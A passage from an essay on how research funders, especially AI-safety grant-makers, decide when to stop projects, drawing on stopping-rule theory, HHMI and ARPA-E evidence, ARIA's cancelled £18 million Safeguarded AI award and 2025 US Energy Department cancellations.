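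The index is guaranteed to give the best choice only if the funder works on one project at a time, idle projects don't change, the results of one project reveal nothing about another, and switching costs nothing. These conditions roughly hold when choosing which version of a web page to show visitors. They don't hold for research grants, because an unfunded team loses its staff and several projects may depend on the same assumption about AI. When switching is costly, no simple score is guaranteed to pick the right project.

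A related rule applies when the funder needs only one good solution. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) gives each option a *reservation price*, z. Once the funder has a result worth more than z, the option is no longer worth trying. z is set so that the cost of trying the option equals the average amount by which its result would beat z, counting results below z as zero.

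If we ignore the milestone and treat the project as a single $3 million bet, its reservation price z solves $3 million = 0.2 × ($20 million − z), so z is $5 million. A long shot that costs $0.5 million and has a 5% chance of the same $20 million result has a reservation price of $10 million. The funder should try the long shot first, even though its expected net value is $0.5 million, half that of the bigger project. That order yields $1.45 million on average, compared with $1.40 million for the reverse, because the long shot sometimes succeeds and the funder then doesn't have to pay the $3 million.

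The rule also determines when to stop searching. If the funder already had a method worth $6 million, the $3 million project would no longer be worth trying, but the long shot still would.

### Real options and the value of waiting

Companies that develop oil fields or mines often have to decide when to spend money they can't recover. *Real options* analysis treats such an investment like a financial option, the right but not the obligation to buy something later. A company that starts a project gives up the option to wait for better information, so the project should be worth more than its cost before the company starts it.

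Suppose another group will publish an experiment next year that is exactly as informative as the milestone. If the funder waits for the result and starts the project only if it is good, the expected net value is 0.5 × ($7.2 million − $3 million) = $2.1 million. That is almost twice the $1.1 million expected from starting now.

But a delay can make the result less valuable. The advantage of waiting disappears if the delay reduces the benefit by 28% or more, for instance because there is a 28% chance that AI developers will need the method before it is ready. Waiting also works only if somebody else produces the information, which won't happen if every funder waits for the others. A funder can use the reasoning behind the pricing formulas in finance but not the formulas themselves, because they need a market price that moves with the project's value, and safety research has no such price.

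### Futility rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long stopped some trials early, partly because it is wrong to keep giving patients a treatment that isn't working. Many trials have a futility rule based on *conditional power*, the chance that the trial will reach its target given the results so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. A committee might recommend stopping if this chance falls below 10% or 20%.

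For example, a trial of 100 patients counts as a success if at least 60 recover. Halfway through, 25 of the first 50 have recovered, so 35 of the next 50 must recover. If the true recovery rate is 65%, as the doctors who designed the trial hoped, the conditional power is 28% and the trial should probably go on. If the rate is 50%, as the results so far suggest, the conditional power is only 0.3%. The same data can justify continuing or stopping, so the committee should choose which recovery rate to assume before it sees any results.

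A grant-maker could easily copy the procedure by agreeing with the research team in advance on what to measure and when, and having somebody with no stake in the project review the results. Copying the threshold would be a mistake, because conditional power doesn't reflect the value of success or the cost of continuing. A funder that stopped every project with less than a 20% chance of success would rule out the grants with a 10% chance that hits-based giving is meant to support.

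### Stopping too early and too late

A funder can see how much extra it spent by stopping a project too late, but if it stops too early, it never learns what the project would have achieved, so it can repeat the mistake for years without noticing.

Which mistake is worse depends heavily on the quality of the signal. If 80% of the projects that will succeed met the milestone, and 50% of the others did, a project that missed it would still have a 9% chance of success. Its continuation value would be $1.8 million, and the funder should ignore the milestone and fund the project to completion. Slow signals have the same problem, because good and bad projects look alike at first. An early review can show whether the team is working, but not much about whether the idea is right.

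Restart costs are another reason for patience. Suppose the second test takes six months, and the funder can keep the team or let it go in the meantime. If rebuilding the team later would cost $0.5 million, the chance to continue the project is worth $0.3 million if the team stays and about $0.09 million if it goes. The funder should therefore pay up to $0.21 million to keep the team. A funder that can pause a project cheaply can be stricter about ending funding.

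A deadline can be a reason to stop funding a project or to continue. If a method will be useless unless it is ready within two years, a slow project loses much of its continuation value, so the funder should drop it sooner. But a replacement would have to start from the beginning, so the deadline may reduce its value even more. A half-finished project that returns $2 per dollar should keep its funding if the alternative would return $3 per dollar but has only a 50% chance of being ready in time.

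Funders who mainly want a few exceptional results have more reason to stop projects. *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (2015) compares funding policies and finds that the best way to get exceptional projects is to start many and abandon a large share of them later, while choosing fewer projects and funding them long-term maximises total expected value. The conflict between these aims is greatest when evaluations are very uncertain at first but soon become more accurate.

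In the example, an accurate test helps more when it comes early. With $30 million, the funder can finish ten projects and expect two successes. If it drops every project that misses its milestone, it can afford about twelve and expect 2.16 successes. If the test comes at the start and costs $0.5 million, it can afford 17 and expect about three.

Nintil, a blog that has examined the evidence on science funding, points out that such models assume a fixed pool of projects. But researchers design projects to suit the funder. If they expect quick cancellation, they may never propose ideas that need a long time to work.

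### Why tolerating early failure can pay

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, examines how the threat of being stopped changes what people try. In his model, a worker chooses between a familiar method and a new one over two periods. The new method is less likely to work at first, but a success would show that it is better than the familiar one.

Suppose a worker has two periods and a familiar method that works 50% of the time. A first success with a new method would raise its estimated chance of working to 70%. Trying the new method first is worthwhile if its initial chance is at least 42%, because the worker can return to the familiar method after a failure. The worker accepts a slightly lower chance of success in the first period to learn which method to use in the second. But if the employer punishes early failure, the worker may prefer the familiar method even when the new one would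 be better for both of them.

Manso shows that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. The employer may have to promise to keep someone on after a failure, even if stopping would by then be better for the employer. Funders shouldn't always be lenient, though, because the threat of stopping also discourages laziness. If laziness is the bigger danger, the best contract can be stricter than the basic rule.

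In the milestone example, the right to stop is worth only $0.1 million. A strict milestone could cancel that gain by leading some teams to replace the ambitious project with a safe one worth $0.5 million. If more than one team in six does this, the funder would do better to promise to finish every project.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to Manso's argument. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* reports that participants running imaginary lemonade stands explored more when their contracts tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those on such contracts ended the experiment at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those on ordinary performance pay. Moving an imaginary lemonade stand is much easier than changing a laboratory's direction,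 so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to research.

### The evidence from long grants

The best-known field evidence comes from American biomedical research. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI funded most of them for five years at a time and let them change direction freely. If it ended an appointment, it kept paying for two more years so that the scientist could find other support. HHMI was lenient at the first review, ending about 16% of appointments, compared with 28% at the second. Recent achievements clearly affected the decision only at the second review.

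The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and paid for specific projects. After adjusting for earlier differences, Azoulay and his co-authors estimated that HHMI support raised the number of publications by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. We would expect both more successes and more failures if they were taking more risks.

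For the first three years after appointment, HHMI scientists published at about the same rate as the comparison group, and they pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that judged the programme in its third year would have seen no benefit.

The 96% figure probably overstates the effect of patience alone. HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and it gave them more money and better feedback. Azoulay and his co-authors acknowledge that its scientists didn't publish more papers per dollar. Nintil calculates that HHMI scientists already had about 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before their appointments, a gap that is hard to adjust for statistically. It also disputes the claim that typical NIH grants lasted only three years, since fewer than 10% were that short. The increase in flops is harder to explain by selection, although HHMI may have picked people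 who were about to take more risks anyway.

Longer grants seem to have little effect by themselves. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a representative sample of professors at large American universities how they would respond to hypothetical grants of random size and length. Only tenured professors said they would take more risks with a longer grant. Changing the size or length by a realistic amount, about 15–30%, shifted the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year.

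These results contradict the HHMI study less directly than they seem to. Myers and Tham varied the amount and length of the grant but not the consequences of failure, and people may not predict their own behaviour well. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that a funder can get bolder research just by adding a year to its grants.

Renewal decisions show whether funders tolerate failure. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) analysed 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, using four measures of risk. On all four, NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth. The gap was 9.5 percentage points, or about a fifth, on the measure based on extreme results, and between 4 and 11 points on the others.

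Part of this penalty may be deserved, because some risky grants produced poor work and public agencies have to show steady results. But the riskier grants that NIH renewed led to papers that patents cited more often. This suggests reviewers held risky work to too high a standard, though patent citations measure only part of the value of research.

Overall, the evidence supports a lenient first review for open-ended research if the funder can tell an honest failure from a lack of effort, which is often difficult. Research on Research Institute's *Can scientific productivity be optimized?* describes a model in which outsiders see only that a project failed, so rewarding effort pushes scientists towards safe projects that are sure to produce something. A funder can reduce this problem by checking effort separately. At the first review, it could ask whether the team ran the experiment properly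 and not hold a negative result against the team, as long as the next step is still worth its cost.

### How milestones get gamed

Goodhart's law applies to milestones because a team's funding depends on meeting them. The team may propose a target it knows it can reach, or test a tool only on cases where it works. It may also put off the part most likely to fail until after it is paid.

Gaming a milestone matters most when it helps bad projects pass. If projects that will fail met the milestone 80% of the time instead of 40%, a project that missed it would still have an 11% chance of success. The funder should finish that project anyway, so the milestone would not affect a sensible decision. A funder that stopped after every miss would expect $0.78 million, less than the $1.0 million it would expect with no milestone. In this example, the milestone stops being useful once bad projects meet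 it more than about 53% of the time.

Scientists often apply for grants to do work they have already partly finished, as both Nintil and Azoulay and colleagues observe. Such a team will reach its first milestones easily, which shows little about what it can do next. But the practice also frees money and time for ideas that reviewers would reject. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop the riskiest of his three proposed projects, a method for changing specific genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it instead, and it later won him a share of a Nobel prize. A strict milestone on the safer projects could have ended that work, although we don't hear about the scientists who ignored similar advice and achieved nothing.

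The best defence is a milestone that is hard for a bad project to meet. For the lie detector described earlier, "trains a detector" is a poor milestone because almost any team can do it. "Detects 80% of lies told by a model the team has never seen, with no more than 5% false alarms" is much better, especially if someone else chooses the model and keeps the test questions secret. A good milestone may still be unfair to a team that learns halfway through that it should pursue a different question. The funder can let the team propose a new milestone, as long as someone outside the team agrees it is at least as informative.

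Funders can also make it less painful to report bad news. HHMI did this generously with two extra years of support, and a smaller funder could offer a few months' salary to a team that reports early that its idea has failed. In the example, the funder could pay each stopped team up to $200,000 before the payments cancelled out the value of being able to stop. A smaller payment could be worthwhile if it persuaded teams to report failures they would otherwise disguise.

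## How funders stop projects in practice, and why losses persist

A funder that knows how to calculate a continuation value can still keep funding a failing project. Someone has to conclude that the project is failing and refuse the next payment. That person often chose the project, hears about it mainly from the team, and has no deadline for deciding.

### Why funders continue too long

*Escalation of commitment* is the tendency to put more money or effort into a failing course of action after committing to it. The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment in which 240 business students played the manager of a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the others were told that a predecessor had chosen. All the students then saw whether the chosen division had done well or badly,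 and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups, including the students who had inherited a predecessor's bad choice, each gave the chosen division less than $10 million on average.

The students who picked a division may have wanted to justify their choice, but they presumably also believed in it, whereas many of those who inherited a choice would have preferred the other division. In 2009 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues took these preferences into account and found that they explained much of the effect. A grantmaker may both want to justify a grant and sincerely believe in it, and the belief is probably harder to correct. In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled decades of research on escalation and found that personal responsibility and money already spent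 both tend to increase it.

Staw and two co-authors later looked for the same behaviour in real lending. They followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks were quicker to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers left. The new managers had less reason to defend the loans, and may also have wanted to record the losses early so that their later results would look better.

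Recipients who may lose their funding add to the pressure by arguing hard to keep it, and they usually know more about the project than the funder does. If the money is public, they can also appeal to the politicians who represent them. Future applicants would benefit if the project were stopped, but they don't yet know that the money could be theirs.

Even a funder with no such pressure can lose a lot if it sets no date for deciding whether to stop a project. Suppose a project costs £50,000 a month for two years, and its prospects collapse at a random point. If the funder reviews the project only at the end, it pays for an average of 12 months after the collapse, or £600,000. With quarterly reviews, it pays for an average of a month and a half, or £75,000. If one project in five collapses like this, the seven extra reviews save an average of £105,000 per project, or £15,000 per review. They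 save less if the team can hide the collapse.

### Quarterly decisions at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's agency for risky energy research, has a decision date every three months. Congress authorised the agency in 2007, modelled on DARPA, the military research agency. Its program directors, who serve terms of about three years, choose and supervise projects. The law requires them to recommend ending projects that fall short of expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review requested by Congress.

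The National Academies chapter *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* describes how the agency reviews its projects. Each quarter the program director meets the team and rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major milestones and may not recover. In the agency's first six years, directors gave green ratings in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. The table shows what happened in the following quarter.

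| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

Ending every project at its first red rating would be too harsh. About a third of red projects improved within one quarter, and at that rate 71% would improve at least once within three quarters. The true recovery rate is probably a little lower, because projects that ARPA-E ended right after a red rating have no later rating and so aren't counted.

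Some of the improvement may also have come from easier targets. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and ARPA-E's database doesn't record why. A director can turn a red rating yellow by helping the team or by easing its milestones, and the ratings alone don't show which happened. The agency has no fixed rule for stopping projects, such as after two red quarters, and some projects with several red quarters in a row went on to finish. The National Academies saw this discretion as useful, for example when a lead scientist falls ill.

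ARPA-E ends few projects early. The National Academies counted 25 terminations among 440 projects, or 6%. In early 2014 the agency's acting director gave a similar figure, 18 of 362, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* (2014). Both figures probably understate the final share because they seem to include projects that were still running. The National Academies describe all 440 projects as completed, but elsewhere count only 234 finished by the end of 2015. If all 25 terminations were among those 234, the share would be 11%. Even at that rate, most projects that got into trouble kept their funding, since 39% had at least one quarter rated red.

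These terminations can't have saved much money. The average award was $2.3 million, so if ARPA-E stopped all 25 projects halfway, it saved about $29 million, or less than 3% of roughly $1 billion in awards. Over the same period it raised budgets by an average of $0.2 million, or about $88 million across 440 projects. But *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that well-rated projects were likely to get the increases, and that projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to be terminated. Staw's students, by contrast, gave extra money to their own failing division.

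### What the ARPA-E data can show about returns

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) is the most detailed study of these decisions. Goldstein and Kearney had already compiled ARPA-E's internal records on 10,227 short proposals, 2,335 full applications and the 234 finished projects as consultants to the National Academies. They found that staff changed projects often, mostly by moving deadlines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. This is weaker evidence against escalation than it may seem, because giving a struggling team another six months also counts as a response.

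Goldstein and Kearney also compared projects whose time or budget ARPA-E had cut with projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. The cut projects were less likely to produce short-term results. Staff may have correctly identified the weakest projects, or the cuts may have disrupted reasonable ones. Nobody knows what those projects would have produced with their full funding, or whether the money did more good elsewhere.

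The study therefore shows that a public agency can adjust its projects in response to bad news, but not that doing so raised the return on the portfolio. Showing that would require comparing them with similar projects that ARPA-E left alone, and waiting long enough for the rare large successes to appear. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that ARPA-E did not yet have a success comparable to the internet or GPS, which people often credit to DARPA. Azoulay and his three coauthors, including Goldstein and Kearney, had all worked on the 2017 assessment, so the main studies of ARPA-E are not independent of one another.

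The possibility of stopping may have helped indirectly by letting staff take more risks at the start. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* that program directors tended to fund proposals that experts disagreed about, with no significant loss in short-term performance. A funder that can stop a project after nine months can take a chance on a proposal that one reviewer loves and another thinks is hopeless.

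Changing the person in charge seems to have mattered less at ARPA-E than at the Californian banks. About 70% of projects changed program director, and the National Academies found no relationship between these changes and early termination. Perhaps the quarterly ratings had already revealed most of the bad news. New directors also had less to gain from blaming a predecessor, because nobody judged them on a single set of accounts.

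ARPA-E's method also needs measurable progress. Azoulay and his co-authors think it suits a mission with quantifiable goals, such as storing electricity for $100 per kilowatt-hour, but would be a poor fit for a project to "revolutionise" our understanding of the brain. AI safety includes both kinds of work. A funder can check every quarter how many attacks a defence stops, but work on a theory of why neural networks learn certain goals may produce nothing measurable for two years. If a funder rated that work quarterly, a red rating would mostly reflect the slowness of the subject.

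In their second assessment, the National Academies (2026) recommended that Congress fund ARPA-E reliably, because the agency reduces the risk of adopting new technologies and makes private investment more likely. In their first, they advised ARPA-E to compile lessons from all its projects, including those it terminated, according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*. That earlier advice would be cheaper for other funders to copy.

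### ARIA cancels an £18 million award

The clearest public example of a funder stopping an AI safety project comes from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. He wanted powerful AI to help run systems like power grids, but only through a "gatekeeper" that would check its work against mathematical guarantees of safety.

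The programme had three parts. One group of researchers would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would try the results in industry. ARIA planned to give the second part, called Technical Area 2, to a single British nonprofit, with £18 million to spend by the end of 2027. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals. In June 2025 it opened the main competition to everyone with a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025). Proposals were due on 1 October, and applicants would hear the result on 17 November.

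ARIA never chose a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop. By this reasoning, the team might well have succeeded, but ARIA would have paid for something it was going to get anyway.

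The decision came close to the application deadline, though ARIA gives no exact date. Dalrymple had told two colleagues that he would probably pick no winner. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him until then that they could abandon the selection so late. He had been about to spend weeks judging a competition he expected nobody to win, simply because it was the next step in the process.

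Several things made this project easy to stop. ARIA had no winning team to disappoint and no contract to break, and Dalrymple's superiors supported him. He also kept the money. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools in the same programme. Staff often defend weak projects mainly because admitting a mistake shrinks their budget, and this transfer removed that incentive. But it also meant that nobody had to show that more spending on tools was the best use of £18 million.

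ARIA left the existing contracts for tools unchanged. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, adds that the first industrial projects would run to their planned end and that a few might be extended. ARIA dropped a second round of those projects. It had paid teams to write proposals for the cancelled part and spent some staff time on it, but it doesn't appear to have published the total. The applicants bore some of the loss too, because they had to write 30 to 50 pages and find at least £3.6 million in conditional promises from other funders.

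The revised programme, which Nora Ammann now directs with Dalrymple as an adviser, focuses on *formal verification*, proving mathematically that software does what its designers specified. AI systems write code much faster than people can check it, so the programme aims to enable AI to write the proofs too. It starts with cybersecurity. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles to build critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team attacks the results, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page. ARIA warns applicants that it may make no awards in some rounds or close the call early. The programme ends in 2027.

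ARIA's technical reasons for the change seem sound, but they explain less well why it gave up the rest of the plan. Applicants could use up to 40 of their 50 pages to describe how they would govern and secure the new organisation, and only 10 for the research. ARIA excluded for-profit companies and ruled out universities as direct hosts because it doubted that they could meet its standards. The award would therefore have created an independent body to develop powerful AI under unusually strict rules, which better commercial models do not replace. Ammann later gave a second reason, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. This weakens the case for the new organisation, but some people might think it made an independent one more valuable.

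### Would a rule have stopped it sooner?

ARIA could have written a rule for cancelling the award before it opened the competition. Suppose it thought the winning team had a 50% chance of producing something worth £60 million by the end of 2027. The expected benefit would be £30 million if nobody else could produce it. If commercial models have a probability d of providing the same thing by then, the expected benefit falls to £30 million × (1 − d), which equals the £18 million cost when d is 40%. ARIA could have promised to estimate d every three months and to cancel the award if it went above 40%. The figures are invented, but choosing real ones would have forced ARIA to consider early how likely commercial models were to provide the same thing.

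It already planned to collect some of the evidence. It asked applicants to test existing AI tools on their proposed measures of progress, and to forecast how far general improvements in AI would move those measures in two years. But its four criteria for judging proposals did not include whether the award was still needed.

A simpler rule could have used the trend that changed Dalrymple's mind. He mentioned four or five frontier models that had beaten expectations. If five models came out at even intervals in the year before the interview, the third arrived around the middle of 2025. A rule requiring a review after three surprises in a row might have revealed the problem at about the time the competition opened, and saved the applicants a summer of work.

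Such a rule is easy to design after seeing the result. If each forecast is a fair median, a new model has a 50% chance of beating it, and three in a row will do so by luck 12.5% of the time. The real figure would be higher, since one wrong assumption about AI progress affects all the forecasts. Skill at writing software also doesn't guarantee skill at writing proofs. So three surprises would have justified a meeting, but not automatic cancellation.

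The delay was probably not very expensive. If ten teams each spent £30,000 on their applications, they lost £300,000 in total, less than 2% of the award. Stopping a year later would have been much worse, because by then the nonprofit would have hired staff and spent millions. ARIA decided quickly once somebody suggested stopping, but that suggestion was a chance remark. A scheduled review would have made somebody responsible for raising the question.

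### The Energy Department cancels 345 awards

In the same year, the US Energy Department stopped projects on a far larger scale. *DOE's 2025 in Review* (Kizer, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counts 345 cancelled awards worth $11.08 billion between 20 January 2025 and 20 January 2026, an average of $32 million each. The department chose only 30 new awards in that time, worth $3.58 billion. The count covers cancellations that the department or the recipient had confirmed publicly, and excludes voluntary withdrawals and the department's loans. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, leads the EFI Foundation, which produced the review.

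The department said the projects had missed milestones or made poor economic sense. Both are good reasons to stop a project, and some of these should probably have been stopped. A new administration may also find it easier to see the failures of the old one, as the new managers at the Californian banks did. Critics objected that the department hadn't published criteria that outsiders could check, and that the cuts followed a political pattern.

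Some evidence suggests a political pattern in the cancellations, but it is incomplete. Clean Air Task Force's *The High Cost of Retreat* lists 321 terminated grants, of which 179 were in districts with Democratic members of Congress and 91 in Republican ones. The other 51 had no usable location or covered several states. The gap is smaller by value, with Democratic districts losing about $3 billion and Republican districts about $2 billion. If the department also cancelled the grants it was still considering, each party's districts would lose about $7 billion. These figures also need a baseline, because if Democratic districts had two thirds of all the grants to begin with, cancelling at random would produce the same two-to-one ratio.

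A better test would compare projects with similar results. If the department ended 40% of the late projects in Democratic districts and 15% of those in Republican ones, lateness would not explain the difference. An outsider would need the department's record of which projects were late, including those it kept funding.

The economic argument has a different weakness, which is that it depends on whose benefits are counted. Resources' *Terminated Projects at the US Department of Energy Need Evidence* argues that judging whether a public grant is worthwhile should include benefits to everybody, including lower carbon emissions. One cancelled project was to capture two million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at a Texas power plant, with $270 million from the government. Over ten years that is $13.50 of federal money per tonne, though the full cost is higher because others would have paid a share.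 A department that gives no weight to emissions could reasonably cancel such a project because its values differ, even if the project had not got any worse.

The department also left many conditional awards undecided, in states led by both parties, according to Latitude Media's *Most of the projects DOE canceled are still in limbo*. A $57 million award to rebuild a power line in North Carolina was still officially active, but no money had been paid. This can be worse for a recipient than a refusal, because the team has to keep its staff and its share of the funding ready in case the payment comes.

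Unpredictable cuts can also damage future projects. Suppose a company considers spending $50 million alongside a federal grant on a project that would bring it $65 million, a profit of $15 million. If the government withdraws halfway, the company loses the $25 million it has spent. If the chance of withdrawal is 20%, the company still expects to gain 0.8 × $15 million − 0.2 × $25 million = $7 million. At 40%, it expects to lose $1 million, so it won't apply. The government then has to offer larger grants or accept applicants who have nothing of their own at stake.

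Congress responded in its 2026 budget by barring the department from ending an award on the basis that it "no longer effectuates program goals or agency priorities", as Kizer and colleagues report. The clause protects recipients when government priorities change, but still seems to allow the department to end a project that misses its milestones. If ARIA had already made its £18 million award, a similar clause might have prevented it from stopping, because the team would have missed no milestones. The work would have become less valuable because of what AI companies were doing.

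### What separates a stopping rule from a discretionary cut

Under a stopping rule, a team that knows its grant terms and its own results should be able to predict fairly well whether the funder will end the project, and so should an outsider with the same records. The three funders differ a good deal in how predictable their decisions are.

| | ARPA-E's quarterly reviews | ARIA's cancelled award | Energy Department's cancelled awards |
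|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping known in advance | Mostly, though staff can change milestones | No | Disputed |
| Reason given | The project's own results | General progress in AI | Missed milestones, poor economics |
| Could outsiders check the reason? | Only with internal data | Partly, from public tests of AI models | Rarely |
| Stage at which funding stopped | During the project | Before an award | Usually after an award |

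By this standard, ARIA's decision was also a discretionary cut, but a fairly good one. ARIA gave a specific reason that outsiders could compare with published measurements, and it acted before anyone had built an organisation around the money. Discretion is useful when something happens that nobody thought to include in a rule. *Optimal Project Management* (2026) models part of this with a funder who can abandon a failing approach and start another when progress falls below a threshold, but the funder has to have thought of the threshold beforehand.

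Milestones alone don't prevent arbitrary cuts. Only 9% of ARPA-E's projects were rated green in every quarter, so a director who wanted to end one of the other 91% could nearly always have pointed to something that had gone wrong. A funder that enforces milestones only against projects it dislikes is still making discretionary cuts. Funders can guard against this by applying the same test to every project on the same dates and publishing how many projects failed but kept their funding.

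A funder can guard against escalation and still keep some discretion by changing the default. Under most grants, the next payment goes out unless someone objects. The funder could instead end the grant at each review unless someone other than the person who chose it writes down why the remaining work is worth its cost. Continuing would then take a little effort, and the funder would have a record to learn from if the decision turned out to be wrong.

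The terms for the lie-detector grant described earlier could fit in a few lines. After six months, an outside tester tries the detector on a model the team has never seen. If it can't catch at least 60% of the lies with no more than 5% false alarms, funding ends after three months' notice. Funding also ends, with the same notice, if a freely available tool passes the 80% target first. The funder can override either condition but must publish its reasons within a month.
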